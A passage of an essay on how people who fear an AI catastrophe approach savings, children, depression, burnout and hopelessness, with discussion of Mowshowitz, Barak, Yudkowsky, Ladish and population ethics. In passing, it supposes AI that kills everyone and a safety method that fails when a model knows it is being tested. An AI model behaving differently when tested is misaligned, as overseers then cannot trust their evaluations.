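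Some people keep saving but avoid retirement accounts. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he wanted his money within reach in case of an AI disaster. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon chose to spend more. Sharon said their children would not be going to college, and that not saving for their education helped the couple afford an extra, very expensive holiday.

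### Mowshowitz's case for a normal life

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz advises against most of this, although he thinks AI is very likely to wipe out everything of value if people build AGI reasonably soon. He tells readers to keep building up assets. Americans can empty a retirement account within about a week for a 10 percent penalty plus tax, and after enough years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. That largely answers Hendrycks's worry, provided the banks stay open during the disaster.

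He also warns against running up debts that you never expect to repay. Someone who is almost sure that AGI will kill everyone by 2050 may still be alive when a loan falls due in 2033. For borrowing to make sense, she must be confident about both the disaster and its date, and have something worth buying with the money. He makes an exception for mortgages. He notes that speaking out about AI or working on it requires much less certainty, so her refusal to borrow doesn't show that she is insincere.

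Much of Mowshowitz's case is about how people feel while they wait. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month but becomes empty over several years. A person who has made no plans for an ordinary future will worry about it, and her family will too. She may also find it hard to admit that she was wrong about AI, because by then she will have given up so much for that belief. He offers no data for these claims and grants that people differ. The Korineks' holiday is compatible with his advice, since he recommends doing the most important things on your list early. Giving up on the children's education would be harder to reverse if AI turned out to develop slowly.

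He compares the present with the Cold War, when RAND Corporation employees working on American nuclear strategy reportedly didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough. He thinks this may not have been so crazy, given how close the world came to war, though those who lived to retire will have wanted the money.

Having children is the hardest part of life to put on hold, because a woman who waits to see what AI does may become too old to have them. Krueger, who fears that people could lose control of AI this year or next, has chosen not to have any, according to Dagens PS. A commenter under Salamon's essay noted that the discussion had treated children mainly as something their parents wanted, and asked whether people who expect a catastrophe in eight years should be having them. Mowshowitz answers that he would much rather exist for a while than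 never exist. That won't persuade someone who thinks it wrong to create a child who will probably die young, but even on Soares's estimate the child has a chance of growing up. Mowshowitz also thinks that parents gain hope and something to protect, and lose less working time than they fear, since nobody can do creative work all day. He would consider different advice only for the very few people who are uniquely placed to help with AI, and he tells readers that they are not among them.

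## Depression and burnout: when illness should come first

Dmitry, an undergraduate, believes that AI safety is the most important thing in his life. He works on it or thinks about it all the time, neglects everything else, and works harder than he ever has, until he burns out. At first he doesn't understand what has happened, and he becomes depressed because he can't work on AI safety.

Ezra recently graduated after doing research on transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Everyone at the leading AI companies and safety groups seems so talented and well educated that he finds it hard even to try. When he finally applies to several, they all reject him. He has bills to pay, so he takes a job outside AI safety, which makes him sad.

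Both cases come from the psychotherapist who described Alex, the anti-ageing researcher who stopped running. The therapist changed the details so that nobody could recognise a client. The cases show what can go wrong for people who care about AI risk, but not how often it does.

Dmitry accepts that he would do the most good in AI safety and ought to work on it, but he can't, at least for now. Ezra may be able to do the work and only have been unlucky. Neither can tell from how bad he feels whether he is unable to do the work or just unlucky.

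### Depression, burnout and reasonable fear

Under DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, a person has major depression if she has had at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks or more, and they seriously distress her or interfere with her life. One of the five must be low mood or a loss of interest and pleasure. The list also includes poor sleep, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness, thoughts of death and, as *Inflammation and Cognition in Depression* quotes it, "diminished ability to think or concentrate, or indecisiveness, nearly every day". Trouble making decisions can therefore count towards the diagnosis, and someone who has it is in a poor state to choose a career.

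The World Health Organization classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Its signs are exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job and reduced effectiveness at it. Burnout and depression overlap a lot, though in principle a burned-out researcher can still enjoy a weekend with friends, while a depressed one may enjoy nothing. Bianchi and colleagues (2021) pooled 14 samples with more than 12,000 people and found that exhaustion was more closely correlated with depressive symptoms than with the other two signs of burnout. Dmitry should therefore see a doctor even if he is sure he is only burned out. Tiredness and low mood can also have physical causes, such as an underactive thyroid.

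Ezra may have neither condition. Most people would be sad after so many rejections. If he sleeps normally and still likes seeing his friends, he needs a plan more than a diagnosis.

Fear of AI is harder to classify, because the danger may be real. Another of the therapist's cases, Bella, is an anxious person who learns that nobody knows for sure how to align AGI. Her own therapist treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychological self-help publisher Clearer Thinking, explained to Rodriguez (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast how this can happen. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a patient who worries that a friend has stopped liking her may list the evidence for and against, and often feels better. Someone who has spent years reading about AI risk has already weighed the evidence and concluded that the danger is serious, so doing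 so again may not help her.

Fear can be reasonable and still be stronger than is useful, so Greenberg doesn't conclude that Rodriguez should stay frightened. Fear prepares people for a short burst of action, and months of it can harm their sleep, digestion and judgement. He asked her to imagine a dial that controlled how afraid she was. She had felt that intense fear was the correct response to such a large problem, but said she would turn it down a lot, though not to zero.

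Some people also go over the danger compulsively. A reader of one LessWrong essay on AI doom thought its approach sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with repeated attempts to explain doom slightly differently in the hope of finally feeling better. The standard treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which the patient faces a distressing thought without performing the ritual they usually use to relieve it. The comment can't establish a diagnosis, but someone who checks AI news forty times a day might recognise the pattern. Scammell and DivineMango (2022), in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of advice from people in the field, warn that conversations about the subject can worsen many existing conditions.

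Anyone who is thinking about suicide should get help now by calling the local emergency number, calling or texting 988 in the United States, or calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. People with depression often believe that others would be better off without them. That belief is a symptom of the illness, not an estimate of their impact.

### How common is it?

Greenberg's team surveyed about 80 people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. The median respondent reported six psychological problems. The table gives the share who reported each problem.

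| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble leaving work behind | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Being burned out | 59% |
| Feeling guilty | 56% |
| Worry or anxiety | 54% |
| Feeling lonely or isolated | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Being afraid of death | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said that these problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. But few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most could still function, though they found it hard to rest, stay motivated and keep work within limits.

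The sample is small, and people who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about struggling. According to the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, the sample also included people who work on factory farming or on building the effective altruism community, so the figures don't describe AI safety workers alone. An earlier survey, *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, had 352 responses, and depression and anxiety were the most common conditions. Its purpose was to learn about the experiences of people who already had mental health problems, so it can't show how common those problems are either.

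It is also unclear whether thinking about extinction is what makes people unwell. Satinsky and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 studies of 23,469 doctoral students and found clinically significant symptoms of depression in about 24 percent of them, though few were working to prevent extinction. The measures differ too much for a close comparison with the 29 percent in Greenberg's survey. Still, early-career AI safety workers have some of the same ordinary troubles as doctoral students, including short contracts, repeated applications and constant comparison with clever people. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time jobs in the field in 2025. Many of those fellowships last only a few months.

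If Ezra's trouble is mainly the job market, calming his fears about AI won't help him much. He may also be reading too much into his rejections. Suppose he applies to ten programmes that each make offers to 5.7 percent of applicants, as MATS did in the summer of 2026. If he has that chance at each and the decisions are independent, all ten will reject him 56 percent of the time. Total rejection is even more common among real applicants, because they differ in ability. Being rejected by all ten is therefore a normal result and only weak evidence that he isn't good enough.

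### Attention, memory and the imagined future

Depression often makes people worse at the kind of thinking that research requires. Rock and colleagues (2014), as described in *Inflammation and Cognition in Depression*, pooled studies of attention, memory and executive function, which includes planning and switching between tasks. Depressed patients scored between 0.34 and 0.65 standard deviations below healthy people on a standard set of computerised tests. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient did worse than 63 to 74 percent of healthy people.

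Some of the difference in cognitive performance remains after mood improves. *Cognitive function following a major depressive episode* (2019) pooled 252 studies, with 11,882 people who had recovered from an episode and 8,533 healthy people. The recovered group did worse on 55 of 75 measures. Most of the differences were small or medium, but those on three measures of long-term memory were large. People with more past episodes tended to do worse. The two groups did equally well on untimed tests of general intellectual ability.

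These studies compare different people, so they can't show that depression caused the whole difference. Some patients may have had weaker attention before they became ill, and *Neurocognitive deficits in depression* raises the possibility that such problems are lasting traits. *Cognitive functioning in the first-episode of major depressive disorder* (2017) found deficits in people who were ill for the first time, so repeated illness can't be the only explanation. *Cognitive rehabilitation for improving cognitive functions* reports that nearly 40 percent of patients with major depression have an impairment in at least one area, so most have none.

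Dmitry's concentration may therefore recover more slowly than his mood. If he goes back to reading machine-learning papers in March and finds them exhausting, he shouldn't conclude that he has no talent for alignment. A trial project is good evidence about personal fit only if he is well enough to do it properly.

Depression also changes how people imagine the future. In one common test, people have a minute to name things that might happen to them over the next week, the next year or the next five to ten years. *Depression Accompanied by Hopelessness Is Associated with More Negative Future Thinking* reports that depressed patients in early studies named about as many bad events as other people but fewer good ones. Patients who also feel hopeless are an exception, as the title indicates, and do expect more bad events. *Prospective mental imagery in patients with major depressive disorder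 or anxiety disorders* describes an earlier study in which depression went with less vivid images of good events, while anxiety went with more vivid images of bad ones.

Psychologists disagree about which comes first. Roepke and Seligman (2015), in *Depression and prospection*, proposed that a bleak view of the future is the core cause of depression, not merely a symptom of it. They thought that depressed people generate too few possible futures, evaluate them badly and hold negative beliefs about what is coming, though they said that the theory needed more research. Later results are mixed:

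- In *Seeing light at the end of the tunnel*, depressed people who could picture good events more vividly were more optimistic seven months later.
- *Does Prospective Mental Imagery Predict Symptoms of Negative Affect and Anhedonia* followed 111 young people in Israel for about three months. How vividly they imagined the future didn't predict their later symptoms, but many of them dropped out.
- *The Relationships between Prospection, Self-Efficacy, and Depression in College Students* tested students twice, ten weeks apart. Depression predicted a more negative view of the future, but a negative view didn't predict depression.

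The student study suggests that low mood makes forecasts more pessimistic, at least over a few weeks. None of this research involved forecasts about AI.

### Why illness can push a decision either way

Depression might make someone give up on alignment. Suppose the civil engineer becomes depressed. When she was well, she expected to save 240 lives in AI safety or 200 in flood defences. She has seen flood walls work many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence kept under control, so her estimate for alignment depends much more on imagining success. If she now finds that hard and halves only that estimate, it falls to 120 and she stays in flood defences. She may also be convinced that she is worthless, and so expect every employer to agree.

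Depression can just as easily lead her to take up alignment work. Under Scheffler's rule with a multiplier of 200, she was free to keep her job, because her loss of 10 good years counted as 2,000, more than the 1,600 that other people would gain. But a depressed person gets little pleasure from a job she used to love. She might put her loss at 2 years, which counts as only 400, and conclude that she has a duty to leave. When she recovers, she may find that she has given up a job she loves.

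Depression can also make someone's friendships, hobbies and place at university seem easy to give up because she no longer enjoys them. Work on AI may then seem like the only thing that could justify her existence. She can look unusually committed, and a manager who sees this as dedication might give her more to do.

She will often do better to delay the decision. Three months is about 0.6 percent of a forty-year career, or about 8 percent of the next three years if she thinks only those matter, and she would probably get less done than usual in those months anyway. If possible, she should choose something she can undo, such as taking sick leave instead of resigning, or suspending her studies instead of dropping out. But if the job itself is making her ill, for example because her manager bullies her, she doesn't need to recover before leaving.

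### Hopelessness as a signal or a symptom

Some people in AI safety think that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than from overwork. On this view, it is miserable to work on something you don't expect to succeed when you also expect its failure to kill you. A holiday won't help, because the problem will still be there afterwards. They think someone with this kind of burnout should first work out how likely her work is to help. If it is very unlikely to, she should take the feeling seriously and do something else.

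This advice is sensible when the project is bad. Suppose a researcher has spent two years on a method for detecting hidden aims in AI systems, and it keeps failing on larger models. Her gloom may be the first sign that she has noticed a problem she doesn't want to admit. But a project with a small chance of success can still have a large expected value. In the earlier example, the engineer had one chance in a million of making the difference, and the expected benefit was still 8,000 lives. People struggle to feel motivated by numbers like that. Someone who judges the work worthwhile but can't bear the odds might do better to choose a project she enjoys for its own sake.

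Ruby (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, thinks that some depression is normal, and perhaps even good, in people who expect a catastrophe, as he does. He compares this expectation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone he loves has the disease. He suspects that the brain withdraws motivation when people are stuck, to stop them from thoughtlessly continuing with something that won't work. But he presents this as a guess, and he also thinks that depression biases every prediction towards the negative. He advises depressed readers to keep eating, sleeping and seeing people, and to try hard to keep their beliefs accurate.

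Some evidence suggests that low mood helps people let go of goals. Wrosch and Miller (2009) followed teenage girls and found that those with more depressive symptoms at the start later became better at giving up unattainable goals. The girls who became better at this went on to have fewer symptoms. But the symptoms were mostly ordinary variations in mood, and severe depression can make people give up goals they could easily have reached.

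According to an older theory, depressive realism, mildly depressed people see the world more accurately than others, who are too optimistic. It began with experiments in which people judged how much control they had over a light. Dev and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with two new groups and couldn't reproduce the result. Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) also found evidence against the theory when they asked people to predict events in their own lives over the following weeks and then checked what happened. The worse people's depressive symptoms were, the more their predictions erred towards pessimism.

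A forecast that someone makes while depressed deserves less trust, though it may still be right. Many people who aren't depressed also think AI could kill everyone. If a researcher put the risk at 50 percent before she became depressed and still does, depression doesn't explain her estimate. But it probably explains a rise from 20 to 90 percent during a month when she slept badly and nothing important happened in AI.

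One common test is to ask whether a person feels hopeless about other things too. If she does, the hopelessness is more likely to be a symptom of depression. The test works less well for AI than for most subjects, because someone who expects everyone to die in five years has a reason to feel hopeless about her pension, her degree and her children's future. It works better with things that AI can't spoil, such as dinner with a friend on Friday. If she expects to feel nothing at the dinner, and then feels nothing, depression is a better explanation than her views on alignment.

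She can also try to say exactly what is hopeless. A colleague can check the claim "This method fails whenever the model knows that we are testing it", but not "Nothing we do will ever matter". She should ask somebody who is well and knows the work, because a colleague who is equally depressed may agree too readily.

A project may be failing while the person who runs it is also ill, and she should then treat the illness even though her gloom has a good cause. Depression can respond to treatment even when a patient has good reason to be afraid. Sharpe and colleagues (2014) studied 500 people who had both cancer and major depression. Half received their usual care, and half joined a programme that combined antidepressants with a talking therapy that helps patients solve practical problems. After 24 weeks, symptoms had fallen by at least half in 62 percent of the people in the programme, compared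 with 17 percent of the others. The treatment didn't require persuading patients that they weren't in danger. Nobody has run a similar trial with people who fear AI, but it would be surprising if a real danger made their depression untreatable.

### No duty, a justification or an excuse

Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can", a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant. If Dmitry can't concentrate for more than twenty minutes, he has no duty to do a full-time research job this month, just as someone with a broken leg has no duty to run. He doesn't need the arguments of Williams or Scheffler, which are for people who could do the work but would rather not.

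Depression more often limits what people can do than stops them from doing anything. Dmitry might manage three hours of work a day if he forced himself, but he would stay ill for longer. He would then need a reason for resting other than being unable to work. In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who justifies an action says that it was right, or at least permissible, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but says that she doesn't deserve the full blame.

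Dmitry's rest is justified if three hours of bad work now would lose him months of good work later. Suppose he had also promised to check a colleague's safety test, and was so ill that he neither did it nor told her. He let her down, so he needs an excuse, and depression is a good one. He has no reason to apologise for resting, but he still has to put things right with his colleague, even if only with a short message asking her to give the test to someone else.

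Someone too ill to work is excused only from what he can't do, and only while he can't do it. He may still be able to call a doctor or accept a friend's offer to make the call. It would be strange to tell him, as some people would, that he has a duty to get well so that he can return to AI safety, because he already feels that he has failed as a means of saving the world, and this is part of his trouble.

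Productivity is an incomplete reason to look after AI safety workers, though arguments for doing so often rely on it. One peer-support programme for effective altruists, for example, reports that it can add four to eight productive hours to a participant's week. But suppose Ezra gets an alignment job that the next candidate would have done equally well. If we count only what he contributes beyond that candidate, his extra hours add almost nothing, yet his recovery matters just as much. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm done by different illnesses, counts a year of severe depression as the loss of about two-thirds of a healthy year, which is a great loss to Ezra whatever he produces.

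A strict utilitarian also counts Ezra's suffering, but would let a large enough benefit to others outweigh it. Scheffler's rule protects him less than one might expect. With a multiplier of 200, two-thirds of a year counts as about 130 years, or a little over three lives of 40 years each, so the rule would still require him to work through a severe depression if doing so really would save 8,000 people. The conflict seldom arises in that form, because severely depressed people rarely do their best work, and someone who keeps working while ill may suffer a great deal without helping anyone. Barczyk, Douglas and Porter (2020), in *Baseline predictors of cognitive change in the treatment of major depressive episode*, note that the cognitive problems of depression harm performance at work and often outlast the low mood.

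### Treatment, and work that helps

Many people recover from depression, but treatment often takes more than one attempt. Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) pooled 228 trials of psychotherapy and found that after about two months, symptoms had fallen by at least half in 41 percent of patients who received therapy, compared with 17 percent of those in usual care. Most patients hadn't improved that much by then, so a slow start wouldn't mean that nothing will work for Dmitry. He can try another therapy, medication, or both. For problems with thinking, *Cognitive rehabilitation for improving cognitive functions* pooled 15 randomised trials with 749 participants and found that training moderately improved executive function, though better scores on such tests don't guarantee better research.

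Time off helps most if he actually rests. Greenberg says people often open social media to unwind but end up reading alarming news, which leaves them tense. Greenberg suggests replacing it with something that meets the same need and they will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or ringing a friend. Replacing it with useful work would not give him the rest he needs.

Work can also be part of recovery. Some people in Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they began doing something concrete about the problem. This fits with behavioural activation, a treatment in which depressed people plan small, worthwhile activities and do them without waiting to feel motivated. Richards and colleagues (2016) assigned 440 depressed adults to either behavioural activation or CBT and found that the two worked about equally well. But the activities in this treatment are manageable and varied,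 unlike those that filled Dmitry's life before he burned out.

The quality of a job matters a good deal for health. Butterworth and colleagues (2011) used seven years of survey data on more than 7,000 Australians and rated jobs by their demands, control, security and whether the pay seemed fair. Unemployed people who moved into good jobs tended to improve in mental health, while those who moved into the worst jobs declined more than those who stayed unemployed. Chandola and Zhang (2018) similarly found that in Britain, unemployed people who took poor jobs later had more biological signs of chronic stress than those who remained out of work. Neither study assigned people to jobs at random, so differences between the people may explain part of the results.

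Those ratings don't measure whether a job might save the world, so a meaningful three-month alignment fellowship could score badly if it has long hours and no promise of further work. Ezra's job outside AI safety may score well if it is secure and his manager is decent. It could be better for his health than another year of applications, and he can still do a small alignment project at weekends if he enjoys it.

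Dmitry might start with a few hours a week on a task with a clear end, such as checking one experiment with a colleague he likes. He should also see friends, sleep properly, and agree with someone beforehand that he will stop if his sleep gets worse. In *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good*, 80,000 Hours collects accounts from 16 podcast guests who have combined demanding work with mental health troubles. Their stories show that a period of illness need not end a career, but the podcast invites people because they have done well, so Dmitry can't use the stories to estimate how likely he is to return to research.

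## Doubting the future: a student's essay, a researcher's reply and Scheffler's doomsday

Depression makes good futures harder to imagine, but people who aren't depressed can also stop believing in the future. In December 2025 a university student who works on AI safety posted an essay on LessWrong about turning 20 the following month. He wrote that over one semester Claude had gone from not understanding his homework to solving it easily. His classmates were joining startups or hurrying through their degrees. In one lecture, the students in the row ahead of him ignored the professor and wrote to hiring managers, hoping to escape the "permanent underclass" of people whom AI would leave without work or wealth. He had stopped going to lectures too.

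He found his position both hopeless and urgent, because his own effect on the risk would almost certainly round down to zero, but this was his only chance to try. For months he had cried at the sight of a leaf or a building, because he didn't want a world with such things in it to end. Part of him wished he lived at a time when he could predict what his thirties would be like, or at least whether he would live to see them. Yet he still worked until he could no longer put a sentence together, spent hours with his friends, and mostly felt lucky to be alive when so much was at stake. He later told readers that the essay sounded more burned out than he was.

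Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied a few days later in *You will be OK*. He thinks societies should prepare even for improbable catastrophes, but that an individual who can't influence some probability X of doom should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Americans and Russians went about their lives for decades under the threat of nuclear war. A sensible person wears a seatbelt, doesn't ride a motorcycle, and then stops thinking about crashes. Barak also expects AI to advance unevenly, so the world will need smart and caring people for at least several more decades. He works on alignment partly because he is optimistic that researchers can largely solve it, though he admits he could be wrong.

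So many readers objected to the title that Barak added an explanation on 1 January 2026. He meant it partly as a prediction that AI will most likely improve most people's lives about as much as industrialisation did, and partly as a working hypothesis that people should live from day to day as if they will be OK, even though they might not be. He didn't mean that every reader would be OK, that a catastrophe was impossible, or that anyone should stop holding AI companies, including his own, responsible.

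### What readers made of the reply

One reader complained that "You will be OK" is a claim of fact, while most of the post defends a way of living. That seems right, and the post argues better for the way of living than for the claim. Suppose AI may kill everyone in 2035 and the student can do nothing about it. His plans for 2040 will matter only if he is alive then, so he can make them as if he will be. But his chance of living that long matters when he decides how much to give up now for the sake of 2040, as it does for retirement savings. Barak's hypothesis is therefore more useful for deciding what to worry about than how much to save.

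Another reader imagined a captain who learns that his ship has an 80 percent chance of hitting an iceberg and tells the crew to focus on the other 20 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because Barak's rule covers only dangers that people can't influence, and a crew can steer around an iceberg. But the student thinks he may have a little influence over the danger from AI too. Barak says that even people whose job is to lower the risk shouldn't spend all their time worrying about it, for the sake of their health and their work. This is good advice about worry, but it leaves open how much of their lives they should devote to lowering the risk.

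Several people thought Barak had addressed the wrong fear. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that the uncertainty itself was the problem, because experts as distinguished as Barak make very different predictions and a young person can't prepare for all of them. Turning to art or family life wouldn't avoid the problem, the employee added, since AI may change those just as unpredictably. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what people worry about, and perhaps not the most important part.

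A reader who felt adrift compared Barak to someone on a hill telling people on the beach that they will be fine as a tsunami approaches. Barak answered that if the danger is extinction, he is standing on two inches of sand. That is true of extinction, but a well-paid professor is much better protected against unemployment, and Barak accepted that he was more secure than most students.

A former hospice worker said that the patients most at peace were usually those who had accepted that they were dying, so reassurance might only encourage denial. Barak rejected the comparison because he considers doom much less likely than death in a hospice. His answer depends on a probability that he had declined to debate in the post. Before writing the post, he had told the student in a comment that the student was extremely likely to live through his 30s and 40s, and one reader asked him to put a number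 on that.

The student and Barak disagree mostly about whether there will be a future. Other people expect humanity to survive but doubt that the future will be good. Still others would bet on a good future but can't make it feel real when they plan. An argument that answers one of these doubts may not answer the others.

### Five percent and ninety-five percent

Suppose the civil engineer thinks humanity has only a 5 percent chance of surviving advanced AI, and a project would raise that to 5.1 percent. As in the earlier worked example, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives in expectation. Raising the chance from 95 to 95.1 percent would save the same number. Each project makes the difference between survival and extinction one time in a thousand, so the engineer has no more reason to skip the first than the second, even though the first feels worse because everyone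 will probably die anyway.

Low odds do weaken the case for alignment work if they also mean that effort changes little, which can happen when several things must all go right. Suppose that survival requires researchers to find a way of aligning very capable AI, the leading companies to use it, and governments to stop everyone else from building something dangerous. If each has a 37 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of survival is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 percent. Raising the first chance to 38 percent then adds only 0.14 percentage points. If the companies and governments were each 90 percent likely to do their part, the same improvement would add 0.81 points, almost six times as much.

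A given amount of work might also multiply the odds of survival by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the earlier example, a thousand workers cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, which raised the odds of survival from 9 to 1 to about 9.1 to 1, an improvement of about 1.1 percent. The table shows what the same proportional improvement would achieve from other starting points.

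| Chance of survival without the workers | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 22,300 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 890 |
| 0.1% | 0.0011 | 90 |

On this assumption, the engineer would do the most good if the chance of survival were about 50 percent. At 5 percent, her work would do roughly half as much good as at 90 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would save fewer people than the 200 she expects to save with flood defences.

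The 200 lives she could save through flood defences depend on survival too, so it doesn't follow that she should then stay in that work. If AI is going to kill everyone before most of the floods come, she has only a 0.1 percent chance of being able to save those people, or 0.2 lives in expectation. Alignment would still save far more lives in expectation. Very low odds of survival favour work that helps people soon, such as nursing, over both alignment and flood defences.

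Nobody knows whether effort multiplies the odds in this way. But an engineer who says "we're doomed anyway" needs to explain both why the odds are bad and why her work would change so little.

### Dignity and outs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought in 2022 that the odds were close to the bottom of the table or below it. In a post on 1 April that year, he announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that it is hard to stay motivated when "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", so he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

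Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech that reuses parts of the post, gives examples of how humanity could die with more dignity. In one, someone warned the managers of the fatal AI project, and the managers had reasonable-sounding grounds for going ahead. Failing that, it is still better if someone tried to produce such a warning but ran out of time.

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Doubling the odds therefore adds the same amount of dignity whether the chance of survival rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from 50 to 67 percent. A person who tries to add dignity is still trying to make survival more likely, but the result she hopes for is a little more dignity, which she can achieve even if everyone dies.

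The logarithm works less well as a literal guide to choosing projects. Suppose the engineer gives equal weight to a 50 percent and a 0.1 percent chance of survival. Project A doubles the odds of survival only if the chance is 50 percent, and project B quadruples them only if it is 0.1 percent. B is twice as good by the logarithmic measure, since quadrupling is doubling twice. But A raises the overall chance of survival by about 8.3 percentage points and B by only 0.15, so A saves more than fifty times as many people in expectation.

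Yudkowsky talked about dignity mainly to prevent self-deception. People who can't bear bad odds tend to assume whatever would let their plan work, and after doing this a few times they are planning for an imaginary world. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, suggests that aiming at dignity distorts people's decisions less than aiming at survival does. It also repeats Yudkowsky's warning against rash actions that most people would think wrong.

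Because of the date, some readers wondered whether the post was a joke. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, didn't think so, since he had heard Yudkowsky make nearly all the same points at other times. Ladish replied about a week later in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument, and his strategy too, but found the slogan depressing. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives.

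Ladish preferred a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, "play to your outs". A player who is far behind will lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She has to work out which cards could still win her the game, called her outs, and play as though she will draw one. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish thought people could face grim probabilities in the same way without giving up hope, and that someone who can't see any outs should spend her time looking for them.

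The most serious objection from readers was that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, whereas a card player can know hers. Someone who decides that delaying AI is the only hope might try something drastic and ruin a better solution she had never heard of. Another reader imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way. Ladish agreed that drastic plans were usually stupid but thought too few people were trying to make good plans. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure.

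The objection matters more when a mistake would do more harm. A researcher who wrongly believes that a new safety test is humanity's last hope wastes a year, but a saboteur who wrongly believes this about her plan could discredit everyone who works on AI safety.

Neither slogan suits everyone. Ladish was very confident that talk of dying was bad for him, but much less confident that his alternative would help others. Some readers were relieved to stop pretending that a plan would work, while others felt that aiming at dignity was like surrendering. Since Ladish and Yudkowsky recommended much the same work, the engineer can reasonably choose whichever phrase keeps her working and honest about the odds.

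In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote about how he stays sane. When journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he tends to answer that he dislikes drama and remembers that it isn't about him. He thinks people who fall apart are often acting out a role they know from stories, and that they can refuse it. He decided to stay sane, though he doubted he could teach anyone else to do it. His approach may help someone who panics partly because she thinks a serious person would. It would be poor advice for someone with depression, who can't recover by deciding to.

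### Would the future be worth having?

A person might expect humanity to survive and still doubt that its survival would be good. Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. On this view, a future full of miserable people, animals or conscious machines would be worse than extinction. A commenter under Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* cited a talk by Max Daniel, who argued that such futures are not much less likely than extinction from AI. The commenter acknowledged that the claim depends on many assumptions.

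Someone who holds this view has less reason to work on survival as such, but may still have strong reasons to work on AI. She might study how to stop powerful AI systems from threatening one another, or whether AI systems can suffer. She would also want to know whether an alignment project could make things worse by almost succeeding. An AI that cared nothing for living things might wipe them out, while one that almost shared human values might keep them alive in terrible conditions.

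In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that the extreme version of suffering-focused ethics, in which reducing suffering is all that matters, implies that a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly ought to do it. Most people take this as proof that other things matter too. Many defenders of suffering-focused ethics agree that killing people is wrong, so they have the usual reasons to protect people now alive.

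David Benatar gives a different argument for pessimism in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. If a couple decide not to have a child, it is good that the child's pains never happen, but it isn't bad that the child's pleasures never happen, because there is no child to miss them. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity died out.

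Benatar's argument implies that a life of bliss spoiled by a single pinprick would be worse than no life at all, which many readers find unbelievable. But even if he is right, AI that killed everyone would be a disaster, because he distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing and thinks that death usually harms the person who dies. He wants people to stop having children, but he doesn't want anyone to kill those who already exist. An engineer who agreed with him would still have strong reason to stop AI from killing her neighbours in 2035, even though she would have no reason to ensure that there are people in 2200.

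Person-affecting views are less pessimistic. On a simple version, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that making people happy is morally good but that creating more happy people is morally neutral. An engineer who agrees can't count trillions of possible descendants among the lives she might save. But the worked example doesn't include them, so its result doesn't change.

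A person-affecting view makes more difference to how fast she wants AI to arrive. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Suppose that delaying it by one year would lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. In expectation, the delay would save 40 million people now alive. But if AI could have prevented all 60 million deaths, more people would die because of the delay than would be saved by it. Somebody who counts future generations would still welcome the delay, because extinction would also prevent every later life. So a person-affecting view can weaken the case for campaigning to slow AI down, but not the case for research that makes AI safer without slowing it.

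Derek Parfit raised a well-known problem for such views. A policy that ruins the environment over two centuries also changes who meets whom and when they have children. The people who inherit the damage would not have existed without it, so the simple version of the view implies that the policy harms none of them, provided their lives are worth living. Most people still think the policy is wrong, which suggests that those who come later matter in some way.

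A writer on LessWrong questioned the opposite assumption, that a future without humans would be worthless. Many people in AI safety fear that unconscious machines will fill the universe with something meaningless. If those futures contain nothing of value, it seems sensible to ignore them and concentrate on the futures in which alignment succeeds, as Ladish's card player would. But the writer thinks that as success comes to look less likely, a person who does this can bear to think about less and less of the future. A card player who loses still has her friends and the rest of her life to go back to, unlike someone whose whole life has become trying to make alignment succeed.

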